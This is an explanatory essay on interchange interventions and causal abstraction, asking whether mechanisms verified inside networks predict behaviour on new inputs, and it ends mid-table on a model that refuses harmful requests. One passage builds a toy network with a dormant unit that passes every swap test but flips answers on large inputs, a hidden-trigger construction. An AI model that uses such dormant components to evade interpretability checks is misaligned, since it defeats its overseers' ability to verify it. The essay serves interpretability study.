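# Do mechanisms verified by interchange interventions predict how AI models will behave in new conditions?

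## What is an interchange intervention, and what does passing one show?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One of its standard tests is the interchange intervention. A researcher proposes a procedure that the network might be following, then runs the network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the state it had on a second input. The network passes if its output changes as it would under the proposed procedure. Networks have passed these tests on tasks such as comparing shapes and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It is less clear what passing shows about a network's behaviour outside the test.

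People often rely on AI models in conditions that nobody has tested. This requires projection, or inferring from tested cases how a model will behave in untested ones. The untested case may be a new input, the same model after more training, or a larger or separately trained model. Most projection relies on behavioural evidence, which is a record of a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings, and two models with the same record can follow different rules.

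One example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy lower, at 79.7%. The figures need not conflict, because the 99.3% compares only the two names, not every word the model might produce.

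Suppose one model answers with the name that occurs only once, and another answers with whichever name comes second in the sentence. Both complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so a test whose sentences all introduce the names in this order cannot distinguish them. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first model still produces "Mary", but the second produces "John". Adding sentences of this form to the test would distinguish these two rules, but other rules could still differ on variations that no tester has thought of. If we could look inside a network and establish which rule it follows, we might be able to predict its answers to those variations too. Whether that works depends on what "following a rule" means for a system made of arithmetic, and on how we could check.

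### Networks as causal models

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which in a language model stand for words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, but the weights are fixed after training.

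Anyone who has a model's weights can read and overwrite every activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the weather or an economy, where nobody can precisely measure or adjust the small parts. In one sense, the causal facts about a network are already known. A full list of weights and activations accounts for every output, but a person reading it would still not know the principle behind those outputs.

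We can state such a principle with a causal model, which consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism for each, meaning a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit as an example. Four input variables, $A_1$ to $A_4$, hold two pairs of items. $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they differ. $B_2$ does the same for the second pair, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. $C$ is therefore 1 when both pairs match or both differ. Psychologists use this task, called hierarchical equality, to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals because it requires comparing the results of two comparisons.

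An intervention on a causal model overrides one of its mechanisms. If we fix $B_2$ at 1, it stays at 1 whatever $A_3$ and $A_4$ are, while $C$ still responds to $B_2$ as before. Interventions reveal differences that don't appear in ordinary runs. For example, a lookup table that lists the right answer for every combination of four items matches the circuit on every input, but it has no $B_2$ to fix.

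A network is also a very large causal model, whose variables are activations and whose mechanisms are weighted sums. Interpretability researchers want a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables, proposed as a description of the procedure the network follows. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds all the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

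### When a small model describes a large one

The formal account of a correct high-level description came from general work on causality. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) starts from cases such as a gas, which can be modelled as some $10^{22}$ molecules per litre or described by its temperature and pressure. Total blood cholesterol is an example of a summary that fails. Researchers once considered it a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind goes up. Interventions on a good high-level variable must have definite effects, and the paper bases its definition, exact transformation, on that requirement.

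Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the definition too permissive. It lets the modeller choose separate translations for states and interventions, and a clever translation of interventions or a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between the two models. They developed a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. Their examples also show why the allowed interventions must be specified. A model of 99 individual voters can be reduced to a model of three group totals if the only intervention is to run or withhold advertisements. If someone can also change a single voter's vote, it is unclear which change to the group totals should correspond to that.

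For deterministic models such as neural networks, the condition fits on one line. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level model, and $i$ an intervention on the network. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished, $\tau$ translates network states into high-level states, and $\omega$ translates network interventions into high-level ones. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

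$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the small model's variables. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the small model. The two results must always match. An ordinary input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the network and the small model must behave the same way on ordinary inputs and also match under interventions on internal variables.

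### Swapping states between inputs

Checking the condition directly would require $\tau$, a map from patterns of activation to values such as "the duplicated name is John", and nobody has that map in advance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using inputs to match activations to values. The network's state on a given input should correspond to the value that the high-level variable takes on the same input.

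The experiment needs two inputs, a base and a source, and an alignment map, which matches high-level variables to parts of the network's internal state. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations in the chosen part. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations in that part with the recorded ones, and recomputes everything downstream. Finally, the researcher makes the matching replacement in the high-level model and compares its output with the network's.

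Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The high-level model first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If some location in the network holds $x+y$, replacing its contents in the base run with those from the source run should change the output from 6 to $4+5+3=12$. But the output would also be 12 if the location held $y+z$, since $1+5+6=12$, so this swap can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A source of (4, 5, 7) can, because the output would be 12 if the location held $x+y$ and 13 if it held $y+z$. Experimenters run many swaps because a single success can provide almost no evidence for a hypothesis.

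The same method applies to IOI. The base is the sentence about John giving Mary a drink, and the source is identical except that Mary gives the drink. In the three-step procedure, the variable "duplicated name" is John on the base and Mary on the source. If a researcher copies the part of the state that supposedly holds this variable from the source into the base, the network should now exclude Mary and answer "John". The rule that always picks the second name has no such variable, so it gives no reason to expect a change.

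The usual summary of many swaps is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. For $n$ pairs of base $b_k$ and source $s_k$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network output after swap}(b_k, s_k) = \text{high-level output after swap}(b_k, s_k)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*. The interesting part of the score comes from pairs that differ, where the network is in a mixed state that no single input need ever produce.

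In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many instances of "every", "no" and "not". A network built on BERT, a language model from Google, reached 88% accuracy on unseen examples, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. Using the swaps, they found part of the task's logical structure inside the BERT-based network and none in the LSTM.

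Two older techniques also look inside a network and are easily confused with swapping. One is the probe, a small separate model trained to read a piece of information off the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues show this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. A swap cannot redirect the output in the predicted way if the network ignores the swapped information.

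Ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. Wang and colleagues relied on it to find the IOI circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when the rest is disrupted. The IOI circuit contains 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on its average value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which erases the information about which name has which role and keeps the rest. Ablation shows that a component matters for the task, but it gives much less evidence about what the component's state represents, since losing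 different kinds of information could harm performance in the same way. Other components may also behave differently after an ablation. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name to the output only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do it.

Many papers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", and some use that term for any replacement of activations, including ones meant only to disrupt. For example, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with unrelated names and measured how far the preference for the right name fell. An interchange test of a high-level model is stricter, because researchers must use that model to predict the new output beforehand.

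### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for hierarchical equality whose every step fits on paper. It takes four numbers and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ. The first hidden layer has four units, two for each pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

If the first pair match, both of its units are zero. If they differ, one unit holds the size of the gap and the other is zero. Adding a pair's two units therefore gives its gap. Call the gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1-g_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_2-g_1)$, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the output unit combines them with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

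$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|g_1-g_2| - 0.99\,(g_1+g_2)\big).$$

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no. When both pairs match, both gaps are zero and so is the output. When exactly one pair differs, its gap enters once with weight 1 and once with weight −0.99, which leaves a small positive remainder. When both differ, the negative terms usually win and the final ReLU turns the result into zero. (The exception is a pair of gaps of wildly unequal size.)

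The printed example gives the last two weights as +0.99, but the network fails the task with those weights because any two differing pairs would give a positive output. The formula for the similar network in the journal article *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.

The high-level model is the circuit with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$. The alignment map assigns $B_1$ to the first two units of the first hidden layer and $B_2$ to the other two. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the high-level model, because an abstraction may leave out parts of the network.

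Suppose the base input is (5, 5, 2, 7). The correct answer is no, because the first pair matches and the second does not. The source input can be (1, 4, 3, 3), or any other input that begins with 1 and 4. The correct answer for (1, 4, 3, 3) is also no. In the swap, we run the network on the base input but replace the values of the first pair's two hidden units with their values from the source run.

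| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output before final ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 5, 2, 7) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 0, 5 | 0.05 | no |
| Source (1, 4, 3, 3) | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0.03 | no |
| Base with first pair's units from source | 0, 3, 0, 5 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | −5.92 | yes |

The last figure is $2 - 0.99 \times (3+5)$. The high-level model predicts the same answer. $B_1$ takes its source value, 0, because 1 and 4 differ. $B_2$ keeps its base value, also 0, because 2 and 7 differ. The two are equal, so $C$ is 1. This is a good test because the network answers no to both inputs when it runs without the intervention, so it could not pass by repeating either answer.

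A wrong alignment map can pass the same test. For example, a map that assigns $B_1$ to the second hidden unit alone passes with the source above, because that unit holds the 3. The swapped layer is again (0, 3, 0, 5), and the answer is again yes. But if the source is (4, 1, 3, 3), the gap is in the first unit and the second is zero. Swapping only the second unit then leaves the base's output at 0.05 and its answer at no, while the high-level model still predicts yes. The map that covers both units passes with either source.

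Swaps also use only states that some input produces. An experimenter could set both of the first pair's units to 3 by hand, but no input can do that, because one of the two is always zero. Under the rule "equal units mean a match", the high-level model would treat the pair as matching, but the network would compute a gap of 6. If the second pair did match, the model and the network would then disagree. Taking states from real inputs avoids this disagreement, which has no bearing on how the network runs, at least for a single variable. A swap can still combine values that never occur together on any one input.

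### Variables spread across many units

The network in the worked example was designed so that each variable has its own units. In trained networks, one unit often helps represent several things at once, so swapping whole units transfers too much or too little information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in a network with two hidden units that computes a logical "and". Inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the hidden units add up to more than 1.8. The network answers correctly on all four input pairs.

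Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and suppose the first hidden unit holds the first input. Copying that unit's value from the source to the base should then give "true and true", and the network should answer true. Instead, the hidden units become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network answers false, because the rotation has mixed each input into both units. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network correctly answers true. The network does contain the variable for the first input, but along a direction that combines both hidden units.

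Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, write the operation compactly. Let $h$ be the list of activations in a layer, and let the columns of a matrix $W$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the part of the layer assigned to the variable. The swap is

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + W W^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $W^{\top}$ gives the difference between source and base along the chosen directions, and $W$ maps that difference back into the layer. Everything perpendicular to those directions keeps its base value. In the "and" network, $W$ is the single direction (0.94, 0.34).

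We don't know the angle in a real network, but we can learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper. DAS searches for a rotation of the internal state that gives each high-level variable its own subspace, or set of perpendicular directions. Swaps leave the remaining directions unchanged. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation, performs swaps, measures how far the network's outputs are from those the high-level model predicts, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network and the high-level model stay fixed. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of directions for each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

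Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network they had trained on hierarchical equality. The network solved the task perfectly, even with objects not seen in training. They compared three high-level models. One computes both comparisons, one computes only the comparison of the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step, and one stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's behaviour on the task cannot distinguish between them. With 16 units per layer and half of them available for the swap, the IIA in the first layer was 1.00 for both comparisons, 0.90 for the first comparison alone, and 0.52 for the stored identity, which is about chance for a task with two possible answers.

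The test separated descriptions that no record of the network's answers on the task could separate, which is the clearest sense in which looking inside adds information. The 0.90 is consistent with this, since a network that computes both comparisons also computes the first. Location mattered a good deal, as all three models scored 0.50 or 0.51 in the third layer. The rotation also mattered, since the best assignment of whole units that a brute-force search could find reached only 0.60 for the model with both comparisons. These scores call for some caution because they are the best of three runs, on the same pairs that DAS used to learn the rotation.

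A second experiment in the paper shows that a perfect score does not always reveal what a variable stores. It again used BERT, retrained to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A high-level model with one variable for "the first word entails the second" and another for "the sentence contains a negation" reached an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then examined the subspace for the first variable and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word (IIA 0.98). The subspace therefore stored the two words, not a judgement about whether the first entails the second. The same check on the equality network gave 0.51, so its comparison variable was not a stored pair of objects.

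### What a high score establishes

IIA compares only outputs, whereas the condition for causal abstraction covers every variable in the high-level model. In an Alignment Forum post comparing several such tests, Erik and his co-authors conclude that even an IIA of 100% does not guarantee a causal abstraction when the high-level model has several intermediate variables. Their extreme case is a network whose output never changes. Any high-level model with the same constant output will match it on every swap, whatever intermediate steps the model proposes. They also describe an incorrect high-level model that passes every test that swaps one variable at a time, because the output is decided by majority and a single changed variable can be outvoted. Swapping several variables at once reveals the error.

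The score also depends on which pairs are tested. A toy version of hierarchical equality with three shapes has only 81 inputs, so an experimenter can test all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match for their handmade network. A language model accepts far too many inputs for that, so experimenters draw a sample, usually from a few sentence templates. Chang and colleagues note that high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs evaluated but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. If the sample is random, ordinary statistics can extend the result to further in-distribution pairs, which are like those in the sample, but not to out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from it systematically.

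Measuring IIA also requires an alignment map, which specifies where in the network each variable is represented. DAS searches for the map that scores best. A low score may mean only that the search missed the right map, as whole-unit swaps did in the "and" network. A high score depends on both the network and the map, and a search with enough freedom can raise the score even in an untrained network. Finally, IIA is measured on one fixed set of weights, so the experiment would have to be run again after further training or on another model. A high IIA shows that swapping the chosen part of the network's state changes its output as the high-level model predicts, for the sampled pairs of inputs, under one alignment map and in one set of weights.

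## Why would a tested mechanism justify predictions that past behaviour does not?

Hierarchical equality with three shapes has 81 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a tester has watched a network answer 60 of them correctly. There are $2^{21}$ ways to answer the other 21, so about two million rules fit everything the tester has seen. The intended rule is one of them, but the 60 answers give the tester no reason to prefer it to the others.

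The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before the end of this century, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit past observations equally well, but the second predicts that emeralds first observed next century will be blue.

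Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone observes it before $t$, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", which would mean grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. His test was entrenchment, or how often people have already projected the predicate. They have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever. This test may describe human practice well enough, but it doesn't help much with a trained network, which may follow a rule that no one has needed a word for.

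Interchange interventions rule out some of the rules that fit a model's past behaviour. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look alike and weigh the same. We can tell them apart only with a magnet. Swapping a network's internal states is a similar extra test, and it distinguished three high-level models of hierarchical equality that agree on every input.

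But any set of swaps also covers only a finite number of inputs. Following Goodman, one could propose that a subspace holds the comparison of the first pair on every input tried so far and something else on all the others. Every successful swap fits that proposal. Interventions therefore justify predictions about new inputs only if we also have a reason to expect causal findings to hold outside the experiment.

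### Relations that survive change

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, ties explanation and prediction to invariance. A generalization is invariant if it would still hold under a relevant range of changes. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so the link between needle and storm breaks when we intervene on the needle. By contrast, the rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch holds whether we pull the spring by hand or hang a weight from it, and fails only if we stretch the spring so far that it deforms.

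Changes in background conditions matter as well. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical racist society that denies schooling to anyone with dark skin, so dark-skinned people can't read. In that society, genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy. Changing the genes would change who learns to read, so the relation survives an intervention, but it would still give bad predictions about a society that sends everyone to school.

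Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalization can be useful even if it has exceptions or holds only within limits. This suits neural networks, where nobody expects generalizations as strict as laws of nature. If a high-level model has a high IIA, its generalizations have held under one class of interventions, swaps between sampled inputs. Behavioural evidence shows only that the link from input to output held as the inputs varied. The tested mechanism has held under more kinds of change, including mixed internal states that no single input produces, and on Woodward's account that is a reason to rely on it in new conditions. How strong a reason depends on the conditions. Success on many swaps among short English sentences is weak evidence about long ones, for the same reason that an experiment in Samantha's society is weak evidence about ours.

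### From rats to people

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel asks how scientists can apply a causal finding from a population they have studied to one they can't study directly. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind. Steel's running example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons that moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments did not find this effect in mice. Exposing people to them as an experiment would be unethical, and studies of human populations showed only that exposure and cancer are correlated. Researchers therefore had to work out whether people are more like rats or more like mice.

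Simple induction, as Steel calls it, is the policy of assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, because there we have no specific reasons for doubt. People rely on simple induction when they expect a model to behave in use as it did in testing merely because nothing suggests otherwise.

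A stricter policy would require the same mechanism in both populations, which leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that aflatoxins act by the same mechanism in people as in rats, we seem to need to know already how they act in people, and then we would not need the rats. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, sets two requirements for any account of extrapolation. The account must explain how researchers can establish that an animal is a suitable model with only limited information about people, and how extrapolation can be justified even when the animal differs from people in causally relevant ways.

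Steel's reply, also proposed in that paper, is comparative process tracing. Researchers trace the process in the animal, identify the stages where a relevant difference is likely to arise, and compare the two species only at those stages. Late stages are especially informative, because comparing them also covers the earlier stages if any earlier difference would still show up later.

Mice, rats and humans were most likely to differ in how they metabolise aflatoxins. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver, a product of the poison bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse, although they had not traced the whole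 process in a living person. Trott notes a weakness in a related comparison of the amount of damaged DNA, which compared cells in living rats with human cells in a dish.

The circle is unusual for a neural network because we can run the network on any input we like, but once we have done so, we no longer need a prediction for that input. Predictions are useful for inputs that are too numerous to run or that haven't arrived yet. Steel's reply can work for those inputs if checking a stage of the mechanism takes less work than checking every case.

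Suppose the hierarchical equality network is given 100 new objects. They form 10,000 ordered pairs, and because each input consists of two pairs, there are 100 million possible inputs. If the network compares each pair separately, a researcher could check how it classifies every pair in both positions, which takes 20,000 checks, and then predict all 100 million answers. Recording the network's answers to 20,000 inputs would cover one input in 5,000. The predictions depend on the final step combining the new pairs as it combined the old ones.

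*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) gives two conditions that help judge such a scheme. The extra evidence about the target must be obtainable in practice, and the original finding must still contribute to the conclusion once that evidence has been collected. The pair check meets both conditions because it is feasible and supports a conclusion about the 100 million answers only when combined with the earlier finding that the network works by comparing pairs.

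### Adjusting for known differences

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory of when a causal effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. They call this transportability. Khosrowi's example of extrapolation is microfinance. Access to small loans raises a household's welfare by way of investment in durable goods, and older people invest more. If the target population is older than the study population, the effect there will be larger. If age is the only relevant difference, we can correct for it by reweighting:

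$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\,P^{*}(m).$$

Here $do(x)$ means setting loan access to $x$ by intervention, $y$ is welfare, and $m$ is an age group. $P$ refers to the study population and $P^{*}$ to the target population. We weight the effect for each age group in the study by that group's share of the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim's full method starts from a diagram of causes and effects that marks where the populations may differ. An algorithm then determines which differences matter and derives a formula that adjusts for them.

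The same correction can apply to an interchange test. Suppose IIA is 0.98 on short sentences and 0.70 on long ones. A test set with 90% short sentences would give an overall IIA of about 0.95. If half the sentences in use are long, we should expect 0.84. But the correction can't account for kinds of sentences that nobody tested, and it assumes that IIA for each group is the same in use as it was in the study.

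Khosrowi stresses that methods of this kind must assume that the causal mechanisms have the same structure in both populations. For exact figures, they must also assume that particular relationships have the same mathematical form and parameters. Researchers can use these methods to work out what would follow if those assumptions were true, but need separate evidence that they are. Joshi and colleagues think the theory could help with model editing, where researchers change a network to alter a fact or behaviour and often find that the edit doesn't carry over to other prompts. They attribute such failures to unexamined assumptions about transportability. They leave for future research whether the theory can be used to predict which prompts an edit will affect.

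### The argument and the steps it leaves out

The case for projecting from a mechanism to a new input can now be set out in steps:

1. Interchange interventions show that, on the tested inputs, the network reaches its answers through the variables and steps of a high-level model.
2. The network has the same weights on every input, so the components that carried out those steps are also there when a new input arrives.
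3. The high-level model gives a definite answer for the new input.
4. Therefore the network will give that answer.

Premise 2 adds something that Goodman's emeralds lack. If a network switches to another rule on new inputs, something in its weights must produce the switch, and in principle a researcher could find it. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because a component can be present and do something different. The argument needs three further assumptions:

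- The network still encodes the new input into the same variables, with the values that the high-level model assigns to them.
- Later parts of the network still use those variables in the same way.
- Nothing outside the mechanism takes over the answer.

With these assumptions added, the conclusion follows, but it is only as certain as they are. Each is a claim about inputs that nobody has tested, so the extrapolator's circle applies again. Steel would advise checking the assumption most likely to fail.

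In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the assumption about encoding with a child who has solved hierarchical equality for shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general procedure and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. Success would require the internal state that represented a match between two faces to also represent a match between two arrows. If the child failed, we would conclude that the state represented sameness only within a limited domain.

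Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement a high-level model without this kind of flexibility, but they argue that how the network implements it matters for prediction. They expect a match to be a better guide to new inputs if its variables are native to the way the network works, and much less useful if it depends on a contrived translation. They suggest this may be part of the reason to prefer linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, though they expect researchers will also have to deal with more complex shapes.

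Premise 2 holds only for new inputs to the same model. Further training changes the weights, so a procedure correctly identified beforehand may no longer be there. Steel discusses a social example, an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained. But two crops meant harvesting fast, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters. This reduced poorer villagers' wages, as well as the feasts and bonuses landowners had used to secure their labour. Someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could still have mispredicted its later state, because the project changed how the economy worked.

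A separately trained model has different weights from the original, so extending the finding to it is more like extending results from rats to people. It requires independent evidence that the second model has the same mechanism.

### A network that passes every swap and then fails

The handmade network for hierarchical equality shows that a perfect test result does not always make a prediction safe. Geiger and colleagues define their high-level model on inputs of 0 and 1. Four such numbers give 16 possible inputs, and the gap within each pair is either 0 or 1. An experimenter could try all 256 combinations of base and source for each of the two comparison variables, and the network would pass every time. It would also pass every test that swaps both variables at once.

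Now let the inputs be any numbers. Call the larger gap $a$ and the smaller gap $b$. Before the final ReLU, the output is

$$(a-b) - 0.99\,(a+b) = 0.01a - 1.99b.$$

The network answers yes if this is zero or less. When both pairs differ, yes is the correct answer, so the network is right only if $0.01a \le 1.99b$, which means

$$a \le 199\,b.$$

If the larger gap is more than 199 times the smaller, the network wrongly answers "no". When one or both pairs match, $b$ is zero and the answer is always right.

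The same limit applies to swaps. Suppose the base is (5, 5, 2, 7), whose second pair has a gap of 5, and we copy in the first pair's hidden units from several sources where that pair's numbers are unequal. The high-level model predicts yes each time, because both pairs now count as unequal.

| First pair of the source | Gaps after the swap | Output before final ReLU | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
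| 1, 4 | 3 and 5 | −5.92 | yes |
| 1, 1.03 | 0.03 and 5 | −0.0097 | yes |
| 1, 1.02 | 0.02 and 5 | 0.0102 | no |

The last swap fails because the next layer responds to the size of each gap, and 5 is 250 times 0.02. The high-level model has no variable for size. This made no difference on inputs of 0 and 1, where all gaps between differing numbers are the same size. The encoding is still correct, since the first pair's two units are unequal and the alignment map translates that as "differ", but the next layer's use of the variable has changed. The failure shows what happens when someone projects the original abstraction beyond inputs of 0 and 1. It does not refute that abstraction, which covers only those inputs.

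Ordinary testing could easily miss the limit. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the network never errs. If 200 is also allowed, it errs on 1,600 of the 1.6 billion possible inputs, or about one in a million. If a tester draws all four numbers at random between 0 and 1, the network errs on about one input in 150, so a tester who tries 100 inputs has a roughly even chance of seeing no errors.

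The limit of 199 comes from the network's weights and appears in neither the record of answers nor the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* gives the last weight as $-(1-\varepsilon)$, which puts the limit at $(2-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 would raise the limit to 1,999. Reducing it to zero would remove the small remainder by which the network detects a single mismatch, and the network would then answer yes to everything. A network of this design therefore always has such a limit, and we could predict its failures from its detailed arithmetic but not from the three-variable high-level model.

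The other two assumptions can fail in the same network. Suppose a camera turns objects into numbers, and the same object comes out as 5 in one photograph and 5.1 in the next. The network finds a gap of 0.1 and treats the two as different. The encoding has failed, and the later steps work correctly on the wrong value.

Adding a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1000)$ and passes its value to the output with weight 1 creates a takeover. As long as the first number is 1,000 or less, the unit is zero and every swap gives the same result as before. On (2000, 2000, 3, 3), the unit adds 1,000 to the output and the network answers no, even though both pairs match. This is Goodman's problem built into a network, except that anyone who reads all the weights will find the extra unit. Reading them all is easy with a dozen units and very hard with billions of weights. Trained networks can also contain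 components that stay inactive in normal use, like the reserve heads in GPT-2 small.

### When two inputs always agree

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that an abstraction can get the mechanism wrong even when no new inputs are considered. Its example has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1. An intermediate variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output copies $X_3$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal.

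The high-level model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. Suppose someone matches the start of the chain to $X_2$, the irrelevant input variable, and the middle to $X_3$. On both inputs, $X_2$ equals $X_1$, so all the values agree. If we set $X_3$ by hand, the output follows it, as the chain predicts. The formal condition for causal abstraction therefore holds, even though the chain has the wrong input variable as the cause. On the input (1, 0), the chain predicts 0, but the true output is 1.

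The post checks interventions only on intermediate variables. If an experimenter could also change $X_2$ alone, turning (0, 0) into (0, 1), the output would stay at 0 where the chain predicts 1, which would expose the false match. The puzzle therefore depends partly on which interventions a test allows, as with Beckers and Halpern's voters. It can arise in practice whenever two properties always occur together in the test inputs, as when IOI sentences all introduce the names in the same order.

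One commenter generalized the problem by noting that, for any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, we can construct another low-level model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on one more, so that the abstraction still holds on the original inputs but fails on the new one. The post's author agreed, and thought that interpretability researchers should work out which assumptions would exclude such cases. On whether causal abstractions guarantee generalization, the author wrote, "really, why would they?" The post itself made a different complaint, that an abstraction can misdescribe a mechanism even on inputs where all its predictions are correct.

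Another commenter suggested that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, which in this example would be $X_1 = X_2$. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good one. Correct predictions are most of what matters to someone who wants to project, so a stated condition is very useful to them. For the handmade network, the condition would be that neither gap is more than 199 times the other, unless one of them is zero. Such conditions are harder to find in a network that nobody designed.

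### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly which causal claim their evidence supports. They apply the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
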